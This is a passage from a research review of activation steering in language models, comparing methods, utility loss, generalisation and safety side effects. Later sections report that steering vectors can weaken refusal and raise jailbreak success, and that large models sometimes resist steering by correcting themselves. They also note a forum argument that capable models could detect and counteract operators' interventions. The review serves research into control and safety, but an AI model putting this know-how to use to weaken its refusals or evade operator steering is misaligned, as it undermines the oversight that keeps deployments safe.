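They suggest that when an activation's length is fixed, making the steered concept stronger shrinks everything else the model needs, as it does from 10 to 7.1 in the example. However, each layer normalises its input, so the next layer receives the same input whether the activation has length 10 or 12. The length matters only when the layer adds its output to the activation, because the same output changes a longer activation less. Strong steering may cause later layers to produce poor outputs, which a longer activation dilutes. Both explanations are still guesses.

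Aparin and Gaintseva also tested the GrAInS formula, adding a fixed λv and then rescaling, with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. It performed almost the same as CAA without rescaling. This appears to contradict the GrAInS ablation, but GrAInS steers every layer and they steered only one. Extra length can build up across layers. For example, adding a vector of length 10 in the same direction at 28 layers adds a total of 280. A layer whose output has length 20 would normally change an activation of length 100 noticeably, but it has little effect on one of length 297. Rescaling at every layer prevents this build-up, so it is probably important for methods that steer every layer, such as GrAInS and ICV, and optional when adding a moderate vector at one layer.

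Keeping the length fixed doesn't guarantee stability either. At high strengths, rotating every activation by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector and rescaling. This may be because rotation disturbs the first token of a prompt, whose activation is normally stable and, in Llama and Qwen models, unusually long. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle turns an activation of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 500 by only about 1 degree, whereas a fixed rotation turns both equally.

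Other researchers report better results from rotation. *Spherical Steering* rotates activations towards a target direction and adjusts the strength to the model's uncertainty. It beat addition-based methods by about 10% on TruthfulQA and two tests of commonsense reasoning, without lowering the quality of open-ended text. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026), rotation defended against harmful prompts better than a matched addition, and both left the activations for harmless prompts mostly unchanged. These results are compatible with the damage at high strength. Rotation also gave the best scores for the steered behaviour in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, even at a target of 0.5. Operators who rotate activations should probably stay at moderate angles, or let the activations grow slightly in length at large ones.

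### Why CAA's damage differs between papers

Panickssery and colleagues reported that CAA hardly changed MMLU scores, while another group found a loss of 17.78 points. The two groups applied different amounts of steering, which helps explain the discrepancy.

Panickssery and colleagues steered one layer with a small λ, and only after the user's prompt, so on a multiple-choice question they steered little more than the answer. Nguyen and colleagues don't list the λ or the layers they used for CAA. They describe adding vectors at every step, layer and position as common practice in work such as CAA, so they may have run CAA that way. Without rescaling, steering every layer and all five solved examples would be a much stronger intervention than the original.

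The way they chose λ could also have made the damage worse. They tuned each method on held-out questions, which for TruthfulQA means choosing the λ that gives the most truthful answers, however much it lowers the MMLU score. Rescaling limits how much a high λ can change an activation's length, but plain CAA doesn't. Too high a λ can cause losses this large. When Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B at every token, it lost arithmetic accuracy, and halving λ restored most of it.

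Both results can therefore be correct, because CAA can be nearly harmless at one layer with a small λ and very harmful in the set-up that Nguyen and colleagues used. Neither result shows whether CAA reduces general ability more than GrAInS does for the same gain in truthfulness. Researchers could test this by running both methods at several strengths, scoring TruthfulQA and MMLU each time, and comparing the MMLU losses where the truthfulness gains are equal.

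### BLEU accuracy doesn't measure fluency

Nguyen and colleagues base their claim about fluency on BLEU accuracy, which compares an answer's wording with a true and a false reference. On TruthfulQA, the scores in percent were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.19 | 47.65 |
| LoRA | 46.81 | 51.96 |
| ICV | 46.60 | 49.09 |
| NL-ITI | 45.71 | 48.62 |
| CAA | 46.52 | 49.63 |
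| GrAInS | **47.91** | **54.09** |

GrAInS scored highest on both models, but this is weak evidence of how well they wrote. The score depends only on whether an answer is closer to the true reference or the false one, and an answer can be far from both. Suppose the true reference is "Bats can see" and the false one is "Bats are blind". The answer "can see can see can see" counts as a success because it overlaps more with the true reference. "Their eyesight is quite good" is fluent and correct but gets no credit because it shares no words with either reference.

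In the same paper, CAA raised Llama's BLEU accuracy by 8.3 points while Llama's MMLU score collapsed, which suggests that BLEU accuracy does not detect a general loss of quality. It is better understood as a second measure of truthfulness, based on written text instead of multiple choice. That makes it useful, since many steering gains disappear when the model has to write.

GrAInS may well preserve fluency, but testing that requires ratings of the text from people or a judge model, a measure of repetition, and longer answers. The TruthfulQA prompt specifies a short, direct reply, which leaves little room for a model to start repeating itself.

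### What happens in longer answers

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates texts with and without that quality, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes those features while the model runs. The researchers had the steered models reason step by step before answering.

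The researchers used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the requested behaviour and for how coherent it was. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
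| Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| Prompt | 2.98 | **4.63** | **66.2** | 3.11 | **4.95** | **86.9** |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 | **3.57** | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| Both | **3.86** | 2.52 | 52.9 | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer was less accurate than prompting, scoring 46% instead of 66% on the smaller model and 73% instead of 87% on the larger one. Coherence on the smaller model fell by half. The drop in accuracy depended on the request. The 8B model scored 60.8% when asked to be concise, but only 24.7%, no better than guessing, when asked to be educational.

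Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering causes the harm, rather than the behaviours themselves, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. This argument is weakened because the prompts barely changed the behaviour, raising the average by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. A prompt that barely changes a model's behaviour can be expected to leave its accuracy unchanged. Better evidence comes from the 8B model, where combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour and more correct answers than Auto Steer alone.

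The tests used only the default steering strength, so a weaker setting might have kept more of the models' ability. An answer also counted as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from formatting errors, although most of the unmarked answers were incoherent.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) varied the steering strength λ from −5 to 5. They steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. Each vector targeted sentiment, readability, toxicity or topic focus, and was computed as a difference of means from 100 contrast pairs.

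Steering controlled sentiment, readability and topic well, but quality fell substantially once the steering strength λ went above 2 or below −2. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that the article never mentioned. With stronger steering, they repeated words associated with the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment vectors than with readability vectors, presumably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its meaning.

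A summary can be fluent and still contain invented facts, so neither a fluency rating nor MMLU would reveal this kind of damage. Anyone who steers a model that summarises or answers from documents should compare its output with the source.

Toxicity vectors reduced quality the most. Llama 8B's output didn't become more toxic than usual until λ reached about 2, but its quality fell substantially once λ passed 1. By the time steering overcame the model's safety training, many summaries just repeated toxic words.

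Prompts hardly affected quality. In the 1B Llama model, they gave about as much control over sentiment as steering at λ = 1 and much less than steering at λ = 2. In larger models, prompting and steering worked about equally well. Using both gave the best balance of control and quality. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 with λ = 0.5 and a matching prompt, but needed λ = 1.5 without the prompt. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving tokens unsteered when their activations already lay beyond the average positive example, which reduced the damage to quality but also weakened control.

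Larger models tolerated steering better in both of these studies. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that their 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than their smaller ones when they turned the activations to the same angle in every model. The other two groups didn't match angles across models, so they may have unintentionally steered the large models more gently.

### Measuring preference and utility together

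A strong vector can change which of two answers a model favours while making both of them unlikely. Xu and colleagues measure these effects separately. For each prompt x they take an answer that shows the desired behaviour, y₊, and a matching one that shows its opposite, y₋. They assume that the probability of each answer is a product:

P(y₊ | x) = U × Q

P(y₋ | x) = U × (1 − Q)

U is the probability that the model does the task properly, whichever way it leans, and Q is the probability that it leans towards the desired behaviour. Dividing one equation by the other removes U, and adding them removes Q. This gives two scores:

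preference log-odds = log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)

utility log-odds = log [ (P(y₊ | x) + P(y₋ | x)) / (1 − P(y₊ | x) − P(y₋ | x)) ]

Suppose a user asks for a one-line restaurant review, and the two answers are "The food was excellent" and "The food was terrible". A vector for positive sentiment might have these effects:

| Steering | P("excellent") | P("terrible") | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
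|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Moderate | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | −2.31 |
| Strong | 0.008 | 0.001 | 2.08 | −4.70 |

Moderate steering reverses the preference with almost no loss of utility. Strong steering gives the best preference score, but it makes the two reviews together about ten times less probable, and the model may be writing "food food wonderful" instead. The main SPA-VL score depends only on whether the preference log-odds are above zero, so moderate and strong steering would score equally.

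The utility score also has weaknesses. It treats every answer except the two references as a failure, so a model that wrote "I loved the soup" would lose utility. Xu and colleagues also allow averaging probabilities per token to compensate for differences in length. If the two answers each averaged 0.6 per token, their sum would be 1.2, and the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

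### Why utility falls

Xu and colleagues trained vectors, LoRA matrices and ordinary weight changes on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then multiplied each by a range of strengths. All three gave very similar curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction.

Their explanation is that a model's activations normally stay in a limited region of the space, and that later layers have learned to handle only that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves it. They represent the resulting loss by a factor D, which is 1 inside the region and falls towards 0 outside it:

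D(λ) = (1 + (λ − λ₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here λ₀ is the strength at which the line comes closest to the usual region, L sets how far an activation can move before the loss becomes serious, and p sets how quickly D falls. Positive and negative steering each have their own values. The two scores then become:

preference log-odds = (αλ + β) × D(λ) + b

utility log-odds = c × D(λ) + d

The number α measures how closely the vector points along the model's preference direction, and β, b, c and d are constants. Steering affects preference in two opposing ways, by pushing along the desired direction and by weakening the whole signal. Only the weakening affects utility.

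For example, let α be 1, L be 25, p be 1, and λ₀, β and b be 0. At λ = 1, D is 0.96 and the preference score is 0.96. At λ = 5, D is 0.5 and the score is 2.5. At λ = 10, D is 0.2 and the score is 2. Doubling the strength from 5 to 10 therefore damages the output and also weakens the desired behaviour. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern when steering towards topics. Topical focus increased up to λ = 2 but had fallen by λ = 5 because the text broke down.

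The curves fit the data closely, usually explaining over 95% of the variation. This is only modest evidence for the explanation, because the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues infer the loss from the scores instead of measuring how far activations are from their usual region. They also used curves fitted on training examples to predict scores on test examples. The predictions were mostly good for vectors, but some preference predictions for ordinary weight changes were much worse than guessing the average. The general shape seems reliable, but an operator can't assume that a curve from one set of prompts gives the best λ for another.

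The similar curves also matter when comparing steering with fine-tuning. A LoRA at ten times its trained strength damages a model in much the same way as a steering vector applied too strongly. But developers normally use a LoRA at its trained strength, whereas they have to choose λ for an extracted vector and can easily set it too high.

### Training a vector to keep its utility

Xu and colleagues used this analysis to design a training loss called SPLIT. Writing L₊ and L₋ for the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, it is:

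loss = w₊L₊ + w₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, because even a well-written answer with the undesired behaviour is evidence that the model can do the task. The last term adds a penalty when the desired answer leads by less than a margin θ. If L₊ is 60, L₋ is 65 and θ is 20, the lead is 5 and the penalty is 15γ. Once the lead reaches 20, the penalty is zero and only the first two terms still affect training. The DPO loss, by contrast, can keep falling while both answers become less likely.

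The table shows the concept rating and the usual overall score, both from 0 to 2, for vectors on ten AxBench concepts.

| How the vector was found | Gemma-2-9B: concept | Gemma-2-9B: overall | Qwen2.5-7B: concept | Qwen2.5-7B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.475 | 0.495 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| Difference of means | 1.163 | 1.055 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| Language-modelling loss | 1.700 | 1.449 | 1.575 | 1.580 |
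| RePS | 1.700 | 1.555 | 1.738 | 1.641 |
| SPLIT | **1.850** | **1.648** | **1.813** | **1.650** |

SPLIT had the highest overall score on both models, but its lead over RePS on Qwen was only 0.009. When Xu and colleagues trained LoRA matrices and ordinary weight changes with the same losses, SPLIT clearly beat RePS only with LoRA on Qwen (1.636 against 1.401). The other three differences were below 0.02, in one direction or the other. Each score comes from 80 test instructions, so differences this small don't show that either method is better.

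SPLIT also raised the concept score more consistently than the overall score, which is surprising for a method meant to protect utility. Utility here means the ability to write a sensible answer to the kind of prompt SPLIT trained on. Xu and colleagues didn't test the steered models on MMLU or any other unrelated task, so a SPLIT vector could still weaken a model's knowledge or reasoning.

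## Whether the effect holds on new prompts, other models and safety tests

A steering vector can raise a model's average score while making some of its answers worse. An operator also can't tell from the average whether the vector will work on a different kind of prompt or change behaviour that the test didn't measure.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of CAA on single questions instead of averages. They used 40 sets of questions, mostly about a model's personality or its attitudes to being an AI, and two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They steered the last token at seven strengths, from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, and at each strength subtracted the model's score for the undesired answer from its score for the desired one. A question's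 "steerability" is the slope of a line fitted to the seven differences.

Suppose the difference rises by 1 for each unit of λ on 60% of the questions and falls by 1 on the other 40%. The average slope is 0.2, which looks like a weak but useful effect, even though the vector strongly affects every question and backfires on 40% of them. In several of the 40 sets, the vector backfired on almost half of the questions. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

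Part of this variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B", even though each letter was the desired answer equally often in the training examples, which should have cancelled the letter out of the vector. One corrigibility vector worked better when the desired answer was "B", and one self-awareness vector worked better when it was "A". This bias explained much of the variation in some sets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

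Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and reused the vectors from the ordinary prompts. Behaviours that had responded well to steering mostly still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. The vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This matters because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

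### Predicting which behaviours will respond

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked in the training data for signs that a steering vector would be unreliable. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat with CAA on 36 sets of questions and found two measurements that predict how reliable a vector will be.

The first is how closely the activation differences from the contrast pairs point in the same direction. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Differences of (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. CAA produces the same vector in both cases, but Braun's results suggest that it will work more reliably in the first case.

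The second is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the vector, relative to their spread. If the two groups' averages are 4 apart, the groups barely overlap when each has a standard deviation of 1, but overlap heavily when each has a standard deviation of 4. Steering tends to be unreliable when the overlap is heavy. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

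Both measurements require little extra computation, since they use only the activations already recorded to build the vector. A poor result is a reason to try another method, but probably not a reason to reword the training prompts. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt and found that they produced vectors in clearly different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

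More recent work has tested a wider range of behaviours. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tests 50, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures, and finds that how well steering works varies a lot by type of behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) rates how strongly a model shows each trait, from 0 to 100, with and without a persona vector. A trait is "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is "intractable" if the method gives no usable signal, for example because the model refuses to write the examples needed to build the vector. Steering can also weaken the trait it was meant to strengthen, which gives a negative change in score.

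### The same method on 36 models

Researchers usually test a new steering method on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods use a vector in place of the worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector, researchers give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites, and add up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most. They then add this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is an activation recorded after five examples, and it replaces an existing activation instead of being added to it. If either vector captures the task, the model should do about as well with it as with the examples.

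Each column of the table shows the percentage of all combinations of model and task in which the steered model reached a given share of its accuracy with five examples. The 11 tasks involved single words, such as translations and capital cities.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
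| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even with tuned settings, function vectors reached 90% of the target accuracy in only about half of the combinations. These figures are on the high side because Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for each combination.

The third method, DoLa, changes the probabilities of the next token by comparing the model's final layer with an earlier one. Its original tests covered only the first Llama models. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

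None of these methods adds a behaviour vector like those from CAA or GrAInS, so their success rates don't apply to CAA or GrAInS. The results are still a good reason to distrust a method that has worked on only one or two model families. They are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, which they based on a rank correlation of 0.77 between their two models. The same behaviours can be easy or hard to steer in two models even if one model responds more strongly overall.

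### From short questions to emails and summaries

Prompts in real applications will often differ considerably from those used to build the vector. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the persona-vector method to build vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts were short questions on everyday subjects, such as how to make good coffee. For each style, they tested a few sample questions and chose the layer and λ that made the style strongest while keeping the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher.

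Some styles still barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay style worked badly in both. Emojis were easy to produce in Qwen, and onomatopoeia was easy to produce in Llama. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme is harder because it depends on how each line ends.

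They then used the vectors while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, although the tweet style became stronger. GPT-4.1-mini had rated the answers to the short questions from 0 to 100, whereas GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent loss could come from a stricter judge or a different scale. Rating both sets of texts with the same judge would show whether it does.

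Using several vectors at once made the results worse still. On a 100-point scale, the average style rating was 16 to 40 points lower with two vectors than with one. Most ways of combining them also made the text incoherent. Only scaling each vector to length 1 and averaging them avoided this, with average coherence scores between 76 and 97. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles.

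Averaging the vectors while keeping λ the same partly explains this last result, because each of two vectors gets half the total strength and each of four gets a quarter. Raising λ as vectors are added might restore some of the lost style, as Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge, but every new combination would need more tuning.

### What the GrAInS transfer tests answer

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether GrAInS vectors work on new data. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic continuations, GrAInS lowered the toxicity score by 72%, from 4.18 to 1.15. On POPE, it raised accuracy from 79.85% to 84.06%, cutting errors by about a fifth.

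These results counter one criticism, that the vectors only work on the test they came from. The toxicity result is the more impressive of the two because the model has to write a continuation, whereas on ToxiGen it only has to choose an answer.

However, both transfers stay within one attribute. A vector against toxicity reduced toxicity on other prompts, and a vector against hallucination reduced hallucination on other images. Tan and colleagues also found that many CAA vectors transfer this way. Their main objection concerned the effect on single inputs, which the two averages don't show. With a gain of about 4 points on POPE, steering could have corrected 4% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 12% and spoiled 8%. Nguyen and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many answers improved and how many got worse.

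The transfer tests also don't show whether a vector against toxicity changes something else, such as how readily the model refuses a dangerous request.

### Side effects across seven areas of safety

In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered one behaviour at a time and measured how the others changed. They used 17 datasets covering seven areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning, and tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

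The measure of side effects is the square root of the average squared change in score across the unrelated datasets. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the result is about 3.5. An improvement counts the same as a loss of the same size, because the operator intended neither.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, changed much more, with losses of up to 76%. A test of general ability, such as MMLU, would therefore miss most of the side effects.

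The intended effect was larger than the side effects in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model when the target was bias, but in only two when it was hallucination. Steering against hallucination also changed the political leaning of the models' answers, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. In one experiment, Llama also became more likely to answer harmful requests, even though the method was supposed to limit side effects by steering only some prompts.

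### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method is specific if it changes only what the operator wants to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, and robustness means that it still does so on unusual or hostile inputs.

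Their main example is a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer such requests. They also wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests, so they included examples of correct refusals when building the vectors. The table shows their results before and after steering with the difference of means. The first column of numbers is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The other two are safety scores out of 100, for harmful requests alone and combined with jailbreaks.

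| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points, and it also fell with the four other steering methods. A developer who tested only the first two columns would probably miss this and call the result a success. For Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks by 19 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé describe these losses as 35% to 55%, which are relative figures.

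They trace the problem to how jailbreaks affect the model's activations. A jailbreak works partly by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, and it moves the request's activations towards those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests with activations like these will also make it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones.

Their second example is similar to FaithEval, one of the GrAInS tests. They steered models to rely on a supplied passage over memory, and the models became more easily misled by irrelevant passages. Models that score higher on FaithEval after steering with GrAInS could have the same weakness.

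### Why unrelated vectors weaken refusal

In those experiments, steering targeted refusal directly. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026) found that vectors for other behaviours can also change how often a model carries out harmful requests. They used CAA on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreaks.

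Depending on the vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually below 15 points. One exception was a self-awareness vector that raised the rate in Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a jailbreak.

A vector's effect on safety was hard to predict from the behaviour it represented. A vector for cooperating with other AIs made models refuse harmful requests more often. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights did too, but it also made them refuse many harmless requests.

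The angle between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor of the vector's effect on safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed partly against this direction made the models less safe, and those that pointed partly along it made them safer. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect on one kind of jailbreak. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%. These fits use few points, about nine vectors for the smallest model, judging by its correlation and p-value.

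This overlap is much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for making them safe. Removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction should help if the overlap causes the harm, but it reduced the average change in the success rate by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

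### A repair that works better

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove instead of using the refusal direction. Their method, CAST, looks for a direction whose removal makes the model refuse harmful requests again, without losing the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests than before.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviours and seven attack settings, with the worst single case in brackets.

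| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | **1.5** (**4.7**) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| CAST | **15.7** (**29.5**) | **7.5** (**20.3**) | 2.3 (8.3) |

CAST removed nearly all of the added risk and kept 88% to 113% of the intended change in behaviour, depending on the model. It worked against three kinds of attack not used in its training. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it raised the refusal rate by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector.

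Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is separable from the useful part. But the Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, which suggests that something else is happening too, because removing harm from a vector shouldn't have that effect. One possible explanation is that removing a learned direction can add a push towards refusal. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for the desired behaviour and the second for refusal, and the vector is (1, 0). Removing its part along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), which contains refusal that the original lacked. This can't be the full explanation, because CAST also improved the Qwen models' safety when the vector was subtracted, which would reverse such a push. For an operator, the good practical result matters more than its interpretation, but the main tests covered only three behaviours, chosen because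 they respond well to steering.

### Larger models and resistance to steering

It isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports that CAA becomes less effective as Llama 2 models grow. GrAInS likewise produced smaller gains on a 72-billion-parameter model than on a 7-billion-parameter one. But the effects on safety seem to grow with model size. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction mattered more in larger Qwen models.

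Differences in steering strength may explain part of that trend. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used the same values of λ for every model, but CAA vectors can be longer in models with larger activations. For CAST, Li and Kasneci halved λ for Qwen2.5-14B during training because its activations were larger at the chosen layer.

Large models may also correct themselves while being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation while the steering was still on.

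Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved the answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures include only recoveries stated in the answer, so they may understate how often models drift back to the subject.

The model can restart just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its answer, the copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. They also found that the steered model's relevance score was 54.5 after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage, and 8.7 with neither. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for only about half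 of the improvement after a correction.

Some people on AI safety forums argue that steering may stop working as models become more capable. A model that can detect disturbances to its activations could compensate for them, but it could not distinguish an operator's good purposes from bad ones. McKenzie and colleagues offer some support for this argument. They cite work by Jack Lindsey in which models sometimes detected artificial changes to their activations. They also found that an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 31.7%. Developers increasingly train models to check and correct their own reasoning, which might have a similar effect.

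One reply is that resistance is rare, since more than 96% of the steered answers showed no successful recovery of this kind. Another is that the experiment made mistakes easy to spot, because the researchers set λ high enough to pull most answers off the subject. A vector for politeness or truthfulness keeps answers on the subject, so the model has little to correct. Operators may also be able to weaken the resistance, since switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter.

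Future models could still resist steering more strongly. McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested steering towards honesty or harmful content, where resistance would matter most. The most capable current models are closed, so only their developers can find out whether they resist steering more than Llama-3.3-70B does.
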